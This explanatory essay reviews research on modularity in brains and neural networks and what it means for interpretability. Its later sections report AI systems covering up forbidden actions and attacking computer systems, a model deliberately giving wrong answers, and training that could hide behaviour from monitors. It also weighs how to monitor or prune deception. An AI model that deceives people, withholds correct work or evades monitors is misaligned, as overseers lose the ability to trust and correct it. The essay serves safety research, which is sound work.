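Some tasks seem to require groups of neurons whether or not there is pressure to limit wiring. In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) review models of a task in which the correct response to a stimulus depends on context. For example, a network might receive two signals, *A* and *B*, and have to report *A* in one context and *B* in the other.

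Four neurons can solve this task even if each one responds to both signals. The context switches on one pair of neurons and silences the other:

| Context | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Report *A* | Neuron 1: *A* + *B*. Neuron 2: −*A* + *B* | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 = 2*A* |
| Report *B* | Neuron 3: *A* + *B*. Neuron 4: *A* − *B* | Neuron 3 − neuron 4 = 2*B* |

(A constant baseline would keep the rates positive and cancel in the subtraction.) Neurons 1 and 3 respond to the signals in the same way, so sorting neurons by their responses to *A* and *B* would put them together. But they belong to different groups, because the context activates them at different times and they have different partners. The groups are visible only in how each neuron's inputs relate to its outputs.

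Whether the groups also appear in the neurons' selectivity depends on training. If a network starts with large output weights, training mostly adjusts those weights, and the neurons keep their random mixed responses. If the output weights start small, training also changes the input weights, and neurons become selective for the signal they pass on. Ostojic and Fusi conclude that, in the simple networks they reviewed, this kind of computation requires groups in the connections but not in the responses. The mouse cortex could therefore contain groups that clustering neurons by their selectivity would not find.

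### Forcing two groups to share less information

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, made modules form by rewarding the separation directly. They divided a recurrent network of 40 units into two equal groups and penalised the mutual information between them, which is how much the activity of one group reveals about the activity of the other. A second network estimated this quantity during training. The main network then minimised

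task error + *λ*₁ × (squared weights) + *λ*₂ × (estimated mutual information)

The networks had to remember two independent bits, and brief pulses could switch each bit on or off. Networks trained with the penalty tended to use a separate group of units for each bit, while those trained without it had units that responded to both. The average *Q* of the units' correlated activity was 0.30 with the penalty and about zero without it. Both kinds of network solved the task in all 20 runs, so the modules weren't necessary for good performance.

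The wiring changed less than the activity. Its average *Q* was only 0.11, and in half the runs no clear structural modules appeared. In one such run, the network had almost disconnected one group and used the other for both bits. A nearly useless group shares little information with a working one, so this arrangement also satisfies the penalty.

When structural modules did appear, they developed after the functional ones. The same order occurred in a second task, in which a network had to separate two mixed chaotic signals. The researchers suggest that functional specialisation may drive structural change in developing brains too. But the penalty acts directly on activity, so it's not surprising that activity changed first. In the second task, structural modularity also depended largely on the penalty on squared weights. Without it, the structural *Q* fell from 0.088 to 0.013, while the functional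 *Q* hardly changed.

The experiment shows that separate activity can lead to separate wiring if connections are penalized. It is weaker evidence about why modules arise in nature, because the researchers chose the two groups in advance, and it is unclear what in a brain would correspond to the penalty.

### The convergence argument

If such different pressures all produce modules, perhaps any sufficiently capable system will have them. Salatiello argues that modularity is a fundamental computational principle common to natural and artificial intelligence, citing examples from evolution, neuroscience and engineering. Language models allow a more specific version of the argument:

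1. Brains are modular.
2. Language models develop similar divisions, although they have no metabolic cost.
3. The divisions therefore don't depend on biology, and modularity is a general property of intelligent systems.

The claim that brains are modular is well supported for regions and networks of regions, but it is mostly false for the neurons within a cortical area, at least in the mouse recordings. This is a problem for the argument, because the specialised neurons in language models are mixed together in the same layers.

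Position arguably means little in a language model, because any neuron in a layer can read from the same residual stream. The right comparison may therefore be between the whole model and the whole cortex. Mouse neurons did form groups when researchers pooled certain areas. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a conclusion only about a few broad functions and gives no reason to expect modules at every scale.

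The claim about energy use is roughly correct. Training a language model uses a great deal of electricity, but it doesn't normally penalise a neuron for being active or for connecting to a distant one. Developers do often penalise large weights, which Dorrell and colleagues compare to the energy that connections use, but in their theory the penalty on activity, not the one on weights, separates variables. The divisions in language models are therefore good evidence that functional modularity doesn't require a brain's limits on energy. They provide little evidence about structural modularity, because Han and colleagues, who found the divisions between language and three kinds of reasoning, did not test whether the neurons in each division were strongly connected.

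### What language models inherit from people

Language models learn from human text, so they are not independent of human brains. People write arithmetic problems, stories about other people's feelings and descriptions of falling objects in different words, and often in different documents. A model could develop separate neurons for these subjects because the text is already divided that way. If the division in the text partly reflects how human minds work, some of the model's structure comes from the brain.

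Text contains no map of the brain, so a model trained to predict words would keep the brain's divisions only if they helped it predict. Image networks trained on faces and objects also developed separate pathways without learning from text, but researchers chose those tasks because the human brain seems to separate them. The most plausible common cause may be that the world poses different kinds of problems, such as arithmetic and social life, and any system that has to solve both might benefit from handling them separately. That would be real convergence, but it would depend on the problems as much as on intelligence.

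The models also resemble one another. All six that showed the clear divisions were transformers, and developers train such models on overlapping collections of text to predict the next token, so the results aren't six independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, humans, monkeys and mice inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so their specialised areas don't count as three independent cases.

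Recurrent and convolutional networks provide some of the missing variety. Many of them develop functional modules, but there are counterexamples. Some networks trained on 20 tasks formed only two clusters, and the networks that Tomoda and colleagues trained without a penalty remembered two bits well with mixed units.

### From similar results to a general law

Those counterexamples involve simple tasks, and modules may matter more for learning a task than for performing it once learned. The networks of Clune and colleagues adapted to a new goal many times faster if they had evolved with a connection cost. But the new goal used the same subproblems as the old one, and the existing modules might not have helped with a goal that required dividing the retina differently.

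Salatiello offers a more theoretical reason to expect modules. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method is better than all others on every possible problem. Salatiello concludes that AI researchers should build specialised modules for particular problems instead of one general system. But the theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, including ones with no regularities. A single undivided system could still do well on the problems that occur in our world, and the theorem doesn't imply that a system must be divided into parts to handle several of them.

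Some of Salatiello's examples, such as the layers of a deep network and the blocks of mixture-of-experts models, are there by design, so they aren't evidence that intelligent systems tend to become modular by themselves.

Even genuine similarities between brains and trained networks could have different causes. The benefit of short wiring may help keep related neurons together in the brain, while the structure of text may separate functions in a language model. A defender of modularity could take this as support, since a system under many pressures towards modularity is likely to become modular through at least one of them. This argument suggests that modules are common, which is easier to defend than the claim that intelligence requires them.

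Better evidence would come from networks with different designs that learn from data people did not write. Researchers could then change the structure of the problems while keeping the network the same, as Dorrell and colleagues did on a small scale. If the modules changed with the problems, they would reflect the structure of the task, and a system in a very different environment might have different modules or none.

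## What modularity would do for transparency

A model's answers may not reveal that it is deceiving a user or exploiting a flaw in a test. Interpretability researchers try to detect such behavior from the model's weights and activity. This should be easier in a network made of separate parts with known functions than in one whose functions are all mixed together. Some researchers therefore hope to use the modules that emerge in ordinary training, and others have tried to produce better ones deliberately.

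### Finding modules instead of reading thoughts

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that emergent modules could make large networks safer even if nobody understood them in detail. He took neuroscience as his model, since neuroscientists have linked language, memory and emotion to particular regions without always learning how those regions work. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training gives a network structural modules.
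2. These modules correspond to functions, perhaps including unwanted ones such as deception, aggression or the pursuit of goals.
3. Researchers can find the modules with crude tools, for example by examining the connections or recording which units are active.
4. They can then monitor an unwanted module, or remove it by setting its weights to zero, without reading the network's individual thoughts.

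Ngo called this removal "module pruning". Because pruning would also damage abilities that people want to keep, he suggested retraining the network afterwards, in the hope that those abilities would return and the unwanted module would not. More speculatively, he proposed training a network to misbehave in limited ways so that the misbehaviour would form its own module, which developers could then cut out. He said that the evidence that structural modules match functions was mixed, and that advanced systems might have no modules for the traits we care about.

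The evidence for clear structural modules is weak too. Filan and colleagues found weight clusters that were often more separate than chance, but not by much. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked more directly whether anyone could study such clusters in isolation. They divided the units on both sides of a weight matrix into *k* groups and calculated

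*C* = Σ<sub>inside</sub> *w*² / Σ<sub>all</sub> *w*²

where the top sum includes only the weights between units in the same group. If each of two groups has one internal weight of 3, and two weights of 1 run between the groups, *C* is 18/20, or 0.9. A random division gives about 1/*k*.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, *C* was only 0.6 with two groups, where chance gives 0.5. At that value, 40% of the squared connection strength runs between the groups, so an experimenter who studies only one would miss much of what drives it. *C* fell further with more groups, and a small language model gave similar results. However, *C* covers one layer at a time, and the community of copying heads that Wang found in GPT-2 extended over most of the model's layers. Useful modules could exist across many layers.

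### Brain stimulation with the tools of the 1960s

Quintin Pope is more optimistic in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). He asks readers to imagine researchers studying AI agents built by aliens. The researchers cannot copy, pause or rerun the agents. They may insert at most ten electrodes into each agent, every electrode is much larger than the circuits it touches, and all the equipment dates from the 1960s. Most people would expect the researchers to learn almost nothing.

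Neuroscientists faced much the same conditions and still made progress. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that passing an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain rewarded the rat and changed its behaviour. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963, and the effect has appeared in every vertebrate tested. Brains did not evolve to be readable, so Pope concludes that capable and interpretable designs must be fairly easy to find, and engineers who aim for them should do better than evolution did.

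Pope defines interpretability broadly enough to include the ability to change a system's internal states and get a predictable change in behaviour. Stimulating the reward regions meets that standard, but it doesn't explain how those regions compute anything. Experimenters could also easily tell when the electrode was in the right place, because the animal kept coming back for more current. The effect of stimulating a module for deception might be harder to notice, because the result could be just a plausible answer.

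One of Pope's explanations for the success of brain research is that publication bias and overselling make the results look more impressive than they are. He is unsure what to make of lie detection from brain scans. Even fairly pessimistic studies seem to report accuracies of about 75%, but he doesn't believe claims of 90%.

Pope's other explanations include differences between brains and artificial networks, such as the brain's sparser connections and the extra energy it needs for computations that spread widely. He also blames dropout for making artificial networks harder to interpret. If training switches off 10% of the units at random, a concept stored in one unit is lost 10% of the time, but three copies are all lost only 0.1% of the time. Training should therefore favour spreading each concept over several units. This fits the near-identical units that Lange and colleagues found in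 networks trained with dropout. However, a set of near-copies isn't much harder to understand than a single unit.

Pope also suggests a way to measure progress. Researchers would find the neurons most responsible for a fact, suppress them, and measure how far the model's confidence in the fact drops. They could use the sizes of these drops to compare network designs, or train networks to increase the drop. He warns that such training might improve the measurement without making the network any easier to understand.

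### Functions that stay in place

Some people with a background in neuroscience argue that brains are also easier to read because their functions stay in place. Genes determine most of the long-range wiring before birth, and a neuron can later shift its connections only within a small neighbourhood, so the same function is in nearly the same place in different people. Even after a stroke, much of the recovery comes from surviving neurons at the edge of the damage. A person with electrodes in the brain probably couldn't learn to hide fear by moving the activity elsewhere. In an artificial network, by contrast, a function can end up in almost any layer, or in several places at once, and further training may move it.

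Brains are somewhat flexible. Han and colleagues point out that people who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close to normal abilities. Artificial networks can differ in where a function is located but may still divide functions up in similar ways. The pattern of which tasks shared neurons was similar across the six models that Han and colleagues tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. A researcher could expect the same broad divisions in a new model of this kind but would have to locate the neurons again.

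Fixed locations matter less for AI than for medicine. A surgeon needs to know where language usually is because every patient's brain is different. All copies of a released model have identical weights, so a map of one copy applies to the rest until the developer changes the model. The greater danger is that a function might move during training. If developers penalised a network whenever a monitor detected an unwanted module, training could remove the behaviour, or it could change only the activity the monitor detects and leave the behaviour in place.

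### Neurons with several roles

Removing a module requires a boundary around it, and neurons that serve several functions make that boundary unclear. Interpretability researchers have long regarded such neurons as too complicated to study directly, which is one reason they turned to sparse autoencoders. Recent work suggests they gave up on neurons too early. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that the neurons of language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. They examine the circuits a neuron takes part in and sort its activity into modes. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

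This makes a network easier to describe, but not necessarily easier to take apart. Researchers can describe both roles of the Colorado neuron, but setting its weights to zero removes both. A more precise method might erase a subspace of activity, as Saha and colleagues did, or intervene only when the neuron is in the unwanted mode. Either method would be much less crude than the tools in Ngo's proposal, because researchers would need to know what the neurons were representing at that moment.

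### Locating a function without explaining it

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in early home computers and game consoles, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Many removals stopped all three games and many others had no effect, but some stopped only one game.

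The chip's transistors perform simple operations, such as adding bits, and none is specific to Donkey Kong. One game may fail alone because only that game depends on a particular operation at a critical point. A neuroscientist who found these results in a brain might wrongly report a Donkey Kong transistor. The chip does contain modules, including registers that store numbers, but they serve operations that all programs need, so searching for them game by game would work poorly.

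Language models could have the same problem. If their parts correspond to general operations, such as comparing two statements or tracking what somebody knows, then researchers looking for a deception module might find parts that deception uses and mislabel them as specific to deception.

Understanding what a part of a model computes is useful largely because it allows predictions about untested cases. If pruning a part stopped deception and harmed nothing else, few people would care how the part had worked, but checking that would require testing every way people use the model. Jonas and Kording ran only three games, and their results alone wouldn't let anyone predict what removing a transistor would do to a fourth.

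### Compensation after ablation

Even with a correct map, ablating one part of the network can understate its contribution if other parts compensate. Suppose unit A normally adds 3 to an answer's score and unit B adds 1, but B adds 3 when A is ablated. Ablating A then lowers the total from 4 to 3, so A seems to contribute only 1, although it normally adds 3. Only ablating both units would show how much of the score depends on them together.

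Language models can partly compensate for disabled components. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup attention heads in GPT-2 that took over part of a name-completion task when the researchers silenced the heads that usually performed it. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer partly made up for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so the effect isn't simply a result of training with missing units.

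Compensation is usually incomplete. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, removing a small fraction of a model's neurons still lowered accuracy considerably. But compensation is a serious problem for pruning, because a removal that looks successful in tests might leave a backup that works in other situations. Ngo's plan to retrain the pruned network adds to the risk, because training that restores the wanted abilities could also restore the unwanted one, especially if they share parts. A better test would briefly train the pruned network on the unwanted behaviour, alongside a network that had never learned it. If the pruned network learned it much faster, the removal would have left a lot of it behind.

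Monitoring avoids this problem because recording a module's activity doesn't disturb the network. Monitoring is probably the part of Ngo's proposal most likely to survive.

### Deception and other traits

The best evidence for functional modules in large language models concerns broad domains, namely language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Han and colleagues did not look for modules for traits such as deception or aggression, so their results don't show whether such modules exist.

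Deception may not have its own module. To deceive someone, a model has to represent the truth, predict what the listener will believe, and write a convincing sentence. An honest teacher needs all three abilities too. Deception may therefore be one use of shared parts, much as Donkey Kong is one use of a chip. Removing social reasoning from a model might make it worse at lying, but also worse at tutoring or giving advice. Social reasoning was also the domain with the weakest evidence of separation.

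Monitoring a shared module would produce many false alarms. Suppose a module is active in 99% of deceptive replies and 20% of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 replies, the monitor would flag 99 of the 100 deceptive ones along with 19,980 honest ones, so only about 0.5% of the flagged replies would be deceptive. The monitor could still narrow down the replies that need a closer look, but somebody would then have to interpret the model's reasoning in each one, which is the task Ngo hoped to avoid.

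An experiment at Anthropic examined something closer to a trait. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model withheld correct answers by giving wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

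The researchers traced this to the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option. Features that detect harm interacted with features related to refusal, which reduced the heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

One feature controlled much of a dishonest-looking behaviour, which is encouraging. But the feature is a direction in the model's activity, which the researchers found with a learned dictionary, and not a group of densely connected units. The behaviour also had an obvious trigger, and a model that deceived people for its own reasons might not use the same feature. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. The result supports the hope that some unwanted behaviours have simple internal causes, but it doesn't support Ngo's method of finding them.

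### Training networks to have separate parts

If ordinary training doesn't produce convenient modules, developers could change the training. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark proposed brain-inspired modular training in 2023. It gives every neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training objective:

*λ* Σ *d*ᵢⱼ|*w*ᵢⱼ|

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two neurons and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 costs as much as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1, so training favours short connections. Gradual changes to the weights can't move a neuron that starts in a bad position, so the method also swaps neurons when this lowers the penalty. Golechha and colleagues note that swapping is expensive, which is why it happens only every so many training steps.

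*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested whether this helps researchers find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. Automated circuit discovery removes connections that make little difference to the task. With brain-inspired training, the search was faster and found better and sparser circuits. Sparsity alone might explain some of the improvement, because the penalty pushes weights towards zero, leaving fewer connections to search. A good comparison would be an equally sparse network with no spatial arrangement.

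Golechha and colleagues divided layers into four arbitrary groups and directly penalised connections between them by rewarding a high *C* during training. A small transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly, with the groups completely separated in every component.

Separation also made circuits smaller. On CIFAR-10, the circuits for each class had on average 61.25% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty targeted less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so deleting those connections alone couldn't have caused such a large reduction. The network must have arranged its computation differently.

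But the modules were no more specialised than groups in the ordinary networks. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the ordinary network's groups also specialised in particular classes. When the researchers trained Gemma, a language model from Google, on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version had groups that specialised in particular kinds of question. The modules in GPT-2 couldn't do much alone, since the modular version failed on 80% of the examples when only one module in a layer was left active.

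Separate groups also limit what a layer can represent. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for features grows exponentially with the number of units. Ignoring a constant that makes the real numbers much smaller, we would get about *e*¹², or 163,000, directions from 12 units, but only 4*e*³, or about 80, from four separate groups of three. Golechha and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a sparse autoencoder would have far fewer features to search for, but it also means the network can represent less. They conclude that modularity did not reduce overall performance, though the modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one.

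### Groups that compete for inputs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Baptiste Rossigneux and Karim Haroun left the weights unconstrained and made groups of units compete. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest activity stays on. Training rewards a clear winner for each image, but also equal use of all four groups, since otherwise one group could win every time. The competition doesn't use the images' labels.

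On 100 classes of photographs from ImageNet, the method reached 57.84% accuracy, compared with 58.77% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and its most active group rose from 0.036 to 0.649, out of a possible 1.386. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, used the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

These figures show that the groups responded to different images. To test whether recognition depended on them, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it used most, ablated one group at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that group's own classes with the loss on all the others. They also tested networks trained with the clustering method of Golechha and colleagues. The drops are in percentage points:

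| Training | Layer | Drop on the group's own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Weight clusters | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Weight clusters | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Competition | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Competition | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

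Competition clearly improved on ordinary training only in the third layer. In the second layer it hardly helped, even though mutual information rose enormously. This second-layer result fits a known pattern, in which high selectivity does not imply causal dependence.

In the table, the networks with weight clusters had the largest difference in the second layer, and their accuracy of 57.67% was about the same as with competition. This weakens Rossigneux and Haroun's criticism that the clustering method reduces accuracy and fails to produce specialised modules. The more convincing criticism is that one or two of the clustered groups handled most of the classes, whereas competition divided the classes evenly. All these results come from image classifiers with competition in only a few layers, so it is unclear whether the method would separate anything useful in a language model.

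### Experts modelled on brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) decided in advance what each module should do. They copied every layer of a language model four times to create experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, and added a router that sends each token to one expert per layer. They built versions from five small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

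The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which another model, GPT-4o, had matched each sentence to an expert. They then trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole system on 939,000 examples without these labels, and the experts remained largely specialised.

Removing the logic expert substantially lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. The router's use of the social expert also correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence was about mental states. Overall, the model performed as well as or better than comparable models without the brain-inspired division, so this kind of transparency need not make a model less capable, though it does require storing four copies of every layer.

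The boundaries between experts were not entirely clean. Some groups of tasks depended on several experts, and removing the language expert hurt performance on everything. The theory-of-mind localiser was not very good at finding the social expert, though it did better in the larger model. In later layers, the units most selective for language were more often in the world-knowledge expert than in the language expert.

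A router gives developers a readable record of which expert handled each word, much like the crude monitoring that Ngo imagined. The record can show that the social expert processed a word, but not what it computed about the user, and each expert is as hard to read internally as the layer it came from. Experts also use one another's results, so an expert can influence an answer even when the router doesn't select it for the final words.

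Developers could in principle add an expert for an unwanted trait and remove that expert later. Golechha and colleagues mention a related method, gradient routing, which specifies in advance which part of a network learns from which data, so that users can later remove a specific ability. This comes closest to Ngo's idea of giving misbehaviour its own module. But it requires developers to recognise the misbehaviour in the training data, and they may be most worried about behaviour that nobody has labelled.

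### Interpretability in late 2026

Ngo expected that finding modules would be much easier than reading a network's specific thoughts. So far, the reverse seems closer to the truth. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was for years to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, so the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

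Developers can rely less on models' written reasoning than they once could. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted. A map of its modules would at best show which kinds of thinking were involved.

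Because written reasoning may become a poorer guide, Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction in a similar way a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring the results. Both teams share Ngo's view that interpretability can be useful without a full explanation, but neither approach depends on the network having modules.

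The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's recent tools, shows how this is possible. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each input to a system changes each output. The lens averages such tables over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer, which researchers use to read out the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping moments, rather than neurons, into clusters with similar patterns of activity in a layer. They fitted a separate Jacobian to each cluster and mostly discarded the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

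Real modules would still be valuable because a lens can't remove an unwanted ability and can miss concepts that its map doesn't capture. With modules, developers could cut out a part or show that it has no influence on another. But researchers can fit a lens to a model that already exists, while modular training has to begin before anyone knows what the model will do wrong. Developers would also have to accept the drawbacks of modular training in their largest models, where nobody has yet shown that it produces the modules they want.
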